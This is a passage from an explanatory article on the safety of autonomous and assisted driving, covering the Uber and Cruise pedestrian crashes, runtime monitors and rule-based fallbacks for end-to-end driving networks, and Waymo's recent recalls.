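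Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed for which Volvo had designed the pedestrian function. But the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and the same car model either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

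In Volvo's simulation, the factory system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, just 0.2 seconds before Uber's system detected the emergency. Like the F-16's ground-collision system, Volvo's system acted only when the danger was close, but then acted immediately. In the 17 successful runs, the car slowed enough for the pedestrian to walk out of its path.

### A person as the fallback

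Uber relied on the operator to handle whatever its system could not. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34 percent of that time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

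The NTSB also blamed Uber for failing to plan for this kind of inattention. Research in aviation and other fields has found that people are bad at watching automated systems for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

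The one-second suppression of braking was also too short for the operator to take over. The system gave no alert when the suppression began, and its alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. Attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to an expected hazard, and about 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night, according to studies cited in the engineering consultancy Exponent's report on the San Francisco crash (Cruise, 2024). Even an alert at the start would therefore probably have come too late. The operator could prevent a crash like this only by noticing the danger before the system detected it.

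### The classifier's error and the designers' decisions

The perception system's error was that it never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian and kept changing its classification. The NTSB considers such errors normal in a developmental system that relies on machine learning. They became fatal because of decisions that engineers and managers had made about the rest of the system. Uber had reversed most of these decisions when it resumed testing in December 2018:

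| Decision | Effect in Tempe | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore earlier positions when the label changes | The system did not predict that she would cross | It uses all earlier positions |
| Give no goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk | Even a correct label might not have been enough | Crossing anywhere is a possible goal |
| Suppress emergency braking for one second | The car lost most of its remaining time | No suppression |
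| Brake hard only if this can prevent the collision | No hard braking after the suppression | Hard braking also to reduce the impact |
| Turn off Volvo's emergency braking | No second system could intervene | It stays on, with separate radar frequencies and rules for priority |
| Use one operator, with little supervision | Nobody was watching the road | Two operators, and an alert when the driver looks away |

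When Uber simulated the crash with its new software, the system recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber also reported that removing the suppression had not increased hard braking for false alarms. That result comes from tests at 25 mph or less, at first on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so it is weak evidence about traffic at 45 mph.

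Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. The NTSB recommended that the state review companies' safety plans before allowing tests. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to make its voluntary safety reports compulsory and to evaluate them.

### San Francisco: a pedestrian thrown into the lane

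The Cruise car, with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A pedestrian entered the crosswalk against her signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from impact with the Cruise car | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
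|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends commands to brake and steer | 19.1 |
| 0 | It hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath | Up to 7.7 |
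| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a stop | – |
| 8.8 | It stops after dragging her about 20 feet | 0 |

Most of these details come from Exponent's report, which Cruise commissioned and published with a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the timelines in the two reports and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

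Cruise's system could brake for an object without classifying it first. It lost track of the pedestrian several times after the Nissan hit her, but it still detected that something occupied the space ahead, and it treated any object that was not a vehicle as a possible person. This avoided the worst weakness of Uber's design, but the system issued braking commands half a second after she landed in the lane, and the car slowed by only 0.5 mph before hitting her.

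Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if it had sent the braking command by the moment she landed. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that the industry promotes its cars as having better sensors and faster reactions than people, so human reaction time is a convenient standard here.

Koopman also argues that the danger was visible earlier. About 4.8 seconds before the impact, the system's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them, but the system checked only whether either path would conflict with its own. The robotaxi had also sped up while she was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman considers speeding up then inconsistent with California's rule on approaching pedestrians in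 a crosswalk.

Based on the recorded speeds, a more cautious approach would probably have helped. If the car had stayed at 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres away when she landed, instead of 6.5. Even with the same half-second delay, it could have stopped with gentle braking.

### A frontal impact classified as a side impact

The car correctly detected that it had hit something. The collision system used the object tracks from just before the impact to work out where it had occurred. At that moment, the pedestrian was so low and close that the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The leg was bent towards the next lane, so the resulting track put her beside the car and the system recorded a side impact.

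Because of that mistake, the car used the milder fallback for a side impact, which is to stop in the outermost lane. For a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the system did not accept the position and the car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

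The fallback therefore depended on the same tracking that had lost the pedestrian before the impact. Poor tracking had probably delayed the braking, and it then led the system to choose a fallback for a collision that had not happened. A left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The system briefly detected them but did not track them or recognise them as part of a person.

The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, and the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the other wheels. A monitor for vehicle faults detected the mismatch through the wheel sensors and triggered a stop. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The monitor worked because it used wheel data rather than the object tracks, but it needed about four seconds to react, and the car took another three to stop.

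### When a stopped car may move again

Cruise wanted its cars to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, such a stop does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. Leaving the traffic lane often makes sense, and Cruise was under pressure to have its cars do so because stranded ones had blocked streets and obstructed emergency services.

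After a collision, however, Koopman argues that the car should not move until the position of every nearby pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone underneath it, is unambiguous. He suggests waiting briefly for remote assistance. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Exponent likewise concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

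Remote staff are not a complete solution. Cruise's team initially described the crash as a minor collision, and Koopman found no sign that anyone there called the emergency services. But if the car waits by default, a slow or mistaken response from a remote operator does less harm. The default would need exceptions where staying is clearly dangerous, such as on a railway crossing.

Koopman also thinks that Cruise removed human supervisors from its cars too early. The Tempe crash gives reason to doubt how much they would have helped before the impact. Their task would have been much easier afterwards, because noticing that the car has just hit a person does not require long vigilance. A supervisor would have had almost two seconds to press the brake before the car started moving again.

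In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars because, according to its recall filing, the cars could wrongly pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of them. NHTSA reports that Cruise had already updated its supervised test cars and would update the driverless ones before they returned to service. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* gives the company's estimate that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, that would be once every three and a half months to three years.

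NHTSA also investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. As Cruise acknowledges, one of the department's stated reasons was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging when the two met the day after the crash.

### When braking is the hazard

Uber's fear of needless braking was reasonable. Before the Tempe crash, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

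The evidence from Cruise is more direct. NHTSA opened an investigation into hard braking by its cars in December 2022. In August 2024, Cruise again recalled the software in its fleet. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists 1,194 units. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* describes the danger as unexpected braking that could lead a vehicle following closely to hit the car from behind. A rule that made cars brake hard at every alarm would create this danger much more often, because so many alarms are false.

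The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a response may be reasonable in a system still under development. It was more critical of combining that delay with a design that did not brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable.

A better limit on suppression would depend on how much time is left. With distance d, speed v and maximum braking b, and ignoring delays in the brakes, the longest wait that still allows the car to stop is

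t = (d − v²/(2b)) / v

This is the braking margin from the F-16 section divided by the speed. At 2.6 seconds before the impact in Tempe, with 50 metres left and braking at 7 m/s², the car could have waited about 1.1 seconds and still stopped. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the result is negative, so any wait made the impact worse. The calculation needs the object's position and an estimate of whether it will be in the car's path, but not its classification.

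This rule would still cause hard braking for a false alarm at close range. Designers can reduce that risk by having the car brake moderately during the wait. One second of braking at 3 m/s² slows the car by almost 7 mph and turns on the brake lights, which warn the driver behind.

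## Production cars driven by end-to-end networks

The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash in detail because Uber's system had recorded a label and a predicted path for Herzberg at every step. An end-to-end driving system doesn't have to produce either. NVIDIA, a chip maker that also supplies driving software, defines end-to-end driving in its safety report as using one unified model that takes in sensor data and produces the vehicle's path. In the older, modular approach, engineers can check what each stage, such as perception or planning, passes to the next.

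When a single network drives the car, a runtime monitor can check the path, the camera images or the network's internal features, but it has no list of the objects the path depends on. Many end-to-end networks also output lane lines or objects, but these may not affect the driving. For example, comma.ai makes openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners add to their own cars. In the release announcement *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai explains that lane lines and road edges are now used only for display, so a correct lane on the screen is weak evidence that the car will stay in it.

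A single network spares engineers from deciding in advance what information the planner needs. A modular system that represents a cyclist only as a box with a speed discards the cyclist's glance over the shoulder before a turn. An end-to-end network can learn to use that glance if its training data include enough examples.

### Training inside a simulator that is also a network

Recordings of good drivers rarely show how to recover from a mistake, so comma.ai trains openpilot in a world model, a neural network that simulates driving. The world model has two billion parameters and learned from 2.5 million minutes of video. It takes recent images and a steering or speed command and predicts what the cameras would record next.

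A much smaller network then drives through these generated scenes and learns to copy the actions the world model outputs. During training, comma.ai adds errors to the steering, the speed control and the observations, so the network practises recovering from them.

Earlier versions of comma.ai's driving network trained in a hand-coded simulator and learned to exploit its flaws. comma.ai expects that a driving network smaller than its simulator will not do this, but that is only a hypothesis. A learned simulator can also reproduce a rare hazard inaccurately because its training data contain too few examples, and the driving network then trains on the inaccurate version.

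### openpilot's separate safety program

openpilot is a Level 2 system, which means that it controls steering and speed while a human driver supervises it the whole time. comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* gives two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately, by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button. And the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely.

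A small program enforces both requirements from the panda, a separate microcontroller between openpilot's computer and the car. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains that the program lets control messages through only after the driver turns on cruise control, and blocks them as soon as the driver brakes or cancels. It also limits the steering and braking commands that openpilot can send. comma.ai concludes that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, so users can replace the network without affecting functional safety.

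This program is much easier to test than a network. Its checks compare numbers with thresholds, so developers can concentrate their tests around those thresholds. They also insert deliberate errors into the code to check whether the tests catch them, which takes about 30 seconds.

The limits still don't guarantee that the car will stay in its lane. At maximum steering, it can move one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds, which corresponds to a constant sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s². A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so it could start to leave the lane in a little over 0.8 seconds. Attentive drivers take longer than that on average to respond even to a hazard they expect, though a driver with both hands on the wheel might react sooner on feeling it turn.

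The program also has no information about the road. It would allow a smooth, gentle path into the back of a parked lorry, because every command on that path is within limits. comma.ai's *Limitations* warns that openpilot may not steer around stopped vehicles, pedestrians or cones, and may not stop in time if the car ahead brakes suddenly. The limits add to these risks by restricting how hard openpilot can brake and how much steering torque it can use in a sharp curve.

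comma.ai accepts these gaps because it considers doing nothing to be always safe in a Level 2 system. The driver may rely on the car not to jerk the wheel, but never to take or maintain an action. This makes sense only if the driver notices that the car is doing nothing. openpilot therefore monitors the driver with a camera and a neural network, and *Limitations* acknowledges that this monitoring cannot always detect a tired or inattentive driver. So although the panda's two rules do not depend on learning, the supervision that makes them sufficient partly does.

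### NVIDIA and Mercedes: a conventional system in parallel

The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software. In January 2026, NVIDIA said it expected the software's Level 2 city driving to reach US roads by the end of the year. An end-to-end system does the main driving, and a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani describes this as redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA has also released Alpamayo, a family of driving models that work through unusual situations step by step. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described Alpamayo as trained "literally from camera-in to actuation-out".

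The most specific public account of how the car selects between the two systems is a diagram in a product brief for Halos, NVIDIA's safety system. NVIDIA (2025) published it before the CLA announcement. In the diagram, sensor data go to both the end-to-end model and a modular system with perception, prediction and planning. Safety guardrails and a check for anomalies and uncertainty follow, and the controller then receives either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan". The network thus drives by default, and a fallback replaces its plan when the plan fails validation.

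Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Huang also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the system. Self Driving Cars 360 describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions that include automatic emergency braking. None of these accounts gives the rule for rejecting a plan, the thresholds, or the car's method for resolving a disagreement about whether an object exists. Without these details, outsiders cannot estimate how often the system would reject a good plan or accept a bad one.

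The choice is difficult because if the conventional system rejects every plan that differs from its own, the car loses the advantages of the network. If it rejects only plans that lead to an obvious collision, it may act too late, as the first monitor on NASA's F-15 did. The fallback plan must also be good enough to use at that moment. According to NVIDIA's safety report, a Level 2 system must detect failures and return control to the driver, but at Levels 3 and 4 the car must continue safely until it reaches a minimal-risk condition. A fallback that is adequate with an attentive driver might therefore be inadequate without one.

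The CLA had the best overall safety score of the 49 models that Euro NCAP, the European crash-test organisation, tested in 2025. The score includes tests of automatic emergency braking, so it is evidence of how well the active safety functions work, but it is weak evidence of how well the car chooses between two plans in city traffic.

### Tesla: the network and its supervisor

In 2024 Tesla replaced most of the hand-written driving code in its Full Self-Driving software with an end-to-end network that uses cameras but no radar or lidar. In privately owned cars the software is a Level 2 system, and the driver is the main protection against its errors. Tesla's robotaxis have used onboard and remote staff.

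Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, defended this approach in October 2025. He argued that human driving judgments, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or briefly use the empty oncoming lane, are easier to learn from data than to write as rules. He also argued that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are hard to define, and that a single network improves more readily with more data. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has objected to extra sensors because a car must choose between them when their readings conflict. That choice is difficult, but conflicting readings also help reveal errors, and a car with only one kind of sensor gives up that independent check.

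US investigators have repeatedly found weaknesses in driver supervision. In Florida in 2016 and 2019, Teslas using Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, drove under lorries crossing the road, and both drivers died. The NTSB found that the drivers relied too much on the automation and that Tesla's design let them stop paying attention. In April 2024, NHTSA closed a broader investigation of Autopilot. The agency had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part, and it judged Tesla's checks on driver attention too weak for what Autopilot let drivers do.

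Most of that evidence predates the end-to-end network, so it is mainly about people supervising automation. NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving itself in October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It wanted to find out whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond properly. In October 2025 it opened another investigation, based on 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. These reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they don't cover every violation or the distance driven without one.

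Koopman argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that Level 2 safety depends mainly on the human supervisor being able to intervene effectively when necessary. A remote supervisor has even less time to intervene than a driver in the car. A car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in five seconds, roughly the time Cruise's staff took to connect after the San Francisco crash. Remote staff can help choose what a stopped car should do next, but they can rarely prevent a sudden collision.

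### How independent the second system is

The three designs protect against different errors:

| Design | What can overrule the network | What that protection relies on | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot | The panda's limits and the driver | Command sizes and pedals; the driver's attention | A smooth path into a stopped vehicle that the driver has not noticed |
| NVIDIA and Mercedes | The conventional system, guardrails and the driver | The car's sensors and a second interpretation of the scene; the driver's attention | An object that both systems miss |
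| Tesla | Mainly the driver, or staff in robotaxis | A person's attention and reaction time | A danger that the person notices too late |

The panda is the most independent because it runs different code on a different chip and uses no images, but for the same reason it protects against the fewest errors.

NVIDIA's parallel system can protect against many more, but its "classical" half may also rely on machine learning. NVIDIA's safety report describes the older, modular approach as using several deep neural networks for perception. If the classical half also uses such networks, its perception is learned even if its planner and rules are hand-written, and both halves could miss the same pedestrian. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls the safety checks paired with Alpamayo independent, but does not report how often the checks and Alpamayo fail together, which would be the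 most useful figure for judging the design.

A human driver supervising the network sees the road independently of it, but may become less watchful as the network improves and fails less often.

### A minimum following distance

Rules are easier to verify than networks, and a conventional safety system can use them to decide when a network's plan is too risky. One of the best-known sets of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. For two cars travelling in the same direction, its minimum distance is

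d_min = max{ 0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f) }

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rule assumes that the rear car accelerates at a, its maximum expected acceleration, during the response time and then brakes at b_r, the minimum braking it must apply. The front car brakes at b_f, its maximum expected braking.

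Take two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 m/s², braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. During the response time, the rear car travels 12.9 metres and speeds up to 26.5 m/s. It then needs 87.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 39.1 metres, so the minimum distance is

12.9 + 87.8 − 39.1 ≈ 62 metres

This is a gap of about 2.5 seconds, and in dense traffic other drivers would often move into it. The minimum distance depends heavily on the braking assumptions. If the rear car were guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s², the minimum would fall to about 18 metres. If the engineers assumed that the front car would never brake harder than 4 m/s², it would be about 23 metres, but the rear car could then hit a front car that braked harder.

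The rule also assumes correct perception. If the front car is travelling at 15 m/s but the network estimates 25 m/s, the minimum distance is 87 metres rather than the calculated 62. If the front car is stationary, the minimum is about 101 metres. If the network misses the front car, the rule has no distance to check and allows the rear car to continue.

A sound rule must also be able to overrule the network. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes an experimental system that supervises driving networks in simulation, and compares it with simpler methods. On 160 routes, adding RSS braking to one driving network raised its average driving score from 66.7 to 69.5, but reduced the share of routes it completed successfully from 63.8 to 55.6 percent. In one scene with animals crossing the road, RSS issued a braking command, but the program kept the network's plan because it had a higher score. The car braked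 later and still collided. In another scene, with a pedestrian in the lane, RSS prevented the collision.

The experiment therefore tests RSS combined with one way of choosing between plans. A design that always obeyed the rule might have avoided more collisions but made less progress.

### When a better driver makes the monitor worse

If a driving network causes a dangerous situation once every 1,000 kilometres, and a monitor prevents 90 percent of the resulting crashes, the car should crash once every 10,000 kilometres. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, presented at the SAFECOMP conference, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether a monitor's success rate can be measured once and reused after each update of the network.

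They trained an end-to-end network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions as training progressed. Its monitor used conventional code and a lidar sensor that the network did not use. It tracked objects ahead, calculated the braking distance and braked in an emergency. The researchers drove every version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, then replayed the same runs with it. They calculated coverage, the share of crashes that the monitor prevented:

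crashes per km with the monitor = crashes per km without it × (1 − coverage)

The table compares the second saved version with the fifth, which had the most training:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50, then 0.29 | 76%, then 57% | 0.120, then 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48, then 0.32 | 73%, then 54% | 0.130, then 0.147 |
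| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69, then 0.51 | 75%, then 60% | 0.173, then 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74, then 0.55 | 74%, then 60% | 0.192, then 0.220 |

The later network drove better than the earlier one in all four conditions, but when each was paired with the monitor, the later one crashed more often in all four. With twice as many vehicles, crashes fell 26 percent for the network alone but rose 18 percent for the network with the monitor. The later network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor handled well, and the remaining ones were harder for the monitor. Reusing the monitor's coverage from the earlier network would have underestimated the later car's average crash rate by 39 percent.

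Adding the monitor still helped every version, partly because its false alarms could not cause crashes. The researchers let it brake only during the last two seconds before a known crash. The cars also crashed every few kilometres, far more often than any car on the road. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that the effect can occur, and do not estimate how common it is in real cars.

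This monitor had only a measured success rate, and that rate depended on which dangerous situations the network produced. With runtime assurance in the F-16, by contrast, engineers could change the primary controller without repeating the safety proof, because the proof covered every command the controller might give, as long as its assumptions held. A company that regularly retrains its driving network should therefore test the network and monitor together after each update, unless it has a proof that covers the change.

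### Letting the safety system use the network

A monitor that ignores the network's outputs can be needlessly cautious. For example, a lidar can detect a parked car in the next lane, but without lane information the monitor may brake for it. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) propose letting the monitor use some of the network's results.

They start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, whose safety layer uses conventional lidar processing to detect obstacles. Detection is guaranteed for an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

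y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the detection program. Lower obstacles have to be closer before detection is certain, and this limits the speed at which the car can be sure of stopping in time. If the network misses an obstacle that matters, the safety layer stops the car.

In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer also uses the network's lane detection. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away. Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the original guarantee if lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, meaning that neither uses the other's output. They forbid the safety layer from using anything that the network's obstacle detection depends on, because one fault could then make both fail.

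The guarantee covers failures of obstacle detection alone. If lane detection fails too, the probability of unsafe behaviour becomes

f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

where f₁ is the probability that the lane error leads to unsafe behaviour directly, f₂ is the same probability for the missed obstacle, and f₃ is the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the result is 0.56. Perception Simplex, which doesn't use the lane information, would have a probability of 0.2, and the network alone 0.92.

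How much this matters depends on how often both functions fail at once. Bansal and colleagues tested the design with TransFuser++, an end-to-end network that outputs both lanes and obstacles. Neither output feeds the other, so they meet the definition of independence. But both come from the same network and sensor data, so glare or an unfamiliar road surface could cause errors in both. The network might miss a stopped lorry and also misplace the lane boundary so that the lorry appears to be in the next lane. The safety layer would detect the lorry but only release the throttle, whereas Perception Simplex would brake. The researchers exclude such cases from both designs' guarantees, since a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway.

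The CARLA experiments tested each version ten times with a network made to miss a stationary obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the car hit it in every run using the network alone and stopped in every run using either safety design. With the obstacle in the next lane, the car never hit it, but Perception Simplex completed only one of its ten runs, compared with seven for Synergistic Simplex, which avoided many needless stops. These tests assumed working sensors, correct lane detection and obstacles that do not move, so they do not cover a pedestrian who walks into the road.

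The safety layer can also send the obstacles it detects back to the driving system and request a new plan before it intervenes. In a separate simulator, this let the car finish 29 of 39 runs instead of making an emergency stop. TransFuser++ could not be included in this test because it cannot accept such constraints. An end-to-end network needs a special input to avoid an obstacle reported by another system, which is a practical disadvantage compared with a modular planner.

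### Last-resort braking that nobody checks

*AutoAgent0* looks for an alternative manoeuvre instead of only braking. A program checks the driving network's planned paths against the output of a separate perception system. If every path fails, a large vision-language model chooses from 15 recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. The program checks its choices too, and the model can try again if they fail.

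On the Fail2Drive benchmark, a set of unusual driving situations in CARLA, one driving network completed 63.4 percent of routes successfully, with an average of 0.445 collisions per route. Checking its paths and braking when one failed the check cut collisions to 0.095, but success fell to 60 percent. Improving perception brought success to 74 percent and collisions to 0.050. Adding recovery manoeuvres raised success to 83.4 percent but almost tripled collisions, to 0.145, because the car now moved in situations where it would previously have stopped. When the simulator supplied perfect information about the scene, success reached 90.3 percent, which suggests that perception was still the main weakness.

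The checking program gives each path a score:

score = N × D × P × (5T + 5E + 2L) / 12

N is 1 if the path avoids predicted collisions, P is 1 if it keeps enough time to spare around pedestrians, and each is otherwise 0. D is 1 if the path ends in a lane, 0.5 if it ends on the shoulder and 0 if it ends off the road. T measures whether the car keeps enough time before a possible collision with another vehicle, E measures progress, and L measures lane keeping. The passing score is 0.43. A path with T = 0 can still score 7/12, or 0.58, if everything else is perfect. Good progress can therefore compensate for a small safety margin around other cars, but not around pedestrians.

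If no manoeuvre passes the check, the car brakes, and this braking does not have to pass it. Stopping is usually the most sensible choice, but a stop can itself score 0.58 if it keeps enough time to spare and ends in the lane. The car may therefore brake unchecked in cases where stopping in the lane is dangerous, for instance with another vehicle close behind. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that this braking lacks the assurance of a checked manoeuvre, so the system's final protection depends on the assumption that stopping is safe enough.

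The simulations also leave out the model's response time. The simulator paused whenever the system requested a recovery manoeuvre, and the typical wait was 4.2 seconds, during which a real car at 50 km/h would travel 58 metres. *AutoAgent0* therefore does not show that the car would be protected during such a delay, and it notes that a real vehicle would need a separate low-level safety control that keeps running while the model computes its response.

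## Waymo's recalls: confident errors that no alarm caught

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. It reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. But between December 2025 and November 2026 it filed at least five recalls. Its cars had driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes, and had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. In many of these incidents, nothing blocked the car's path, and the car misjudged what a sign, a row of cones or a flashing light required it to do.

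Waymo's recall filings, which NHTSA publishes, describe only part of the system. The software predicts what other road users intend to do and weighs competing goals, such as waiting for a bus and not blocking it. Sensors check for people and obstacles, and the car can send a question to remote staff. Waymo also uses maps and weather controls to limit where and when the car drives. Predicting what road users intend usually relies on machine learning, but the filings do not distinguish trained parts from hand-written ones, so it is uncertain how far learning caused each fault.

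### What the crash record can settle

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives older company figures of 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes and 80 percent fewer injury crashes. If these figures are right, they are the best argument in this field for letting learned components drive.

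The precision of an estimated crash reduction depends on how many crashes it is based on. If human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had 5, the reduction would be 95 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 88 to 98 percent. With 20 expected crashes and 1 actual crash, the reduction would still be 95 percent, but the interval would start at about 72 percent.

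A fair comparison also needs a human figure from similar places and conditions, because robotaxis stay out of some weather and off some roads. The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. People often don't report minor collisions, though, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. This matters less for serious crashes, which the police usually learn about.

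Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million vehicle miles. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show a rate below one per 100 million miles, according to the 3/T rule for failure-free testing. A single death would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles. If all 4,488 cars in Waymo's latest recalls drove 100 miles a day, 300 million miles would take about 22 months, and the software would change many times in that time.

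The crash rate is also weak evidence about safety in unusual situations, which make up very little of the distance driven. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the school-bus fault and no collisions. At 95 percent confidence, 12 passes without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of one in five. The true rate is probably far lower, since the cars also detect and avoid pedestrians, but the incidents alone do not show this.

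### Stopping for a bus, then driving on

Waymo designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 it released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do, and by mid-September it had deployed this widely. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), when a car was stopped or stopping for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

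Earlier versions of the software had included the feature that made cars clear the way, without causing this behaviour. The fault appeared only when the feature acted on the new predictions, so testing the two parts separately could have missed it.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Waymo identified the cause in October and updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles and filed the recall on 10 December.

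Press reports differ on how many violations came after the update. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 violations in a letter to NHTSA. According to the letter, as quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, five of them happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the update. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, contradicts the letter by placing all 19 after the update.

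### Floodwater and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable, but slowed down and drove into it anyway. The perception system had detected the hazard, but slowing down was an inadequate response.

The freeway incidents began in the same month. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one case on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

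Waymo restricted freeway driving after the incidents in each area. Between 16 and 29 June it installed software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be inside one. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

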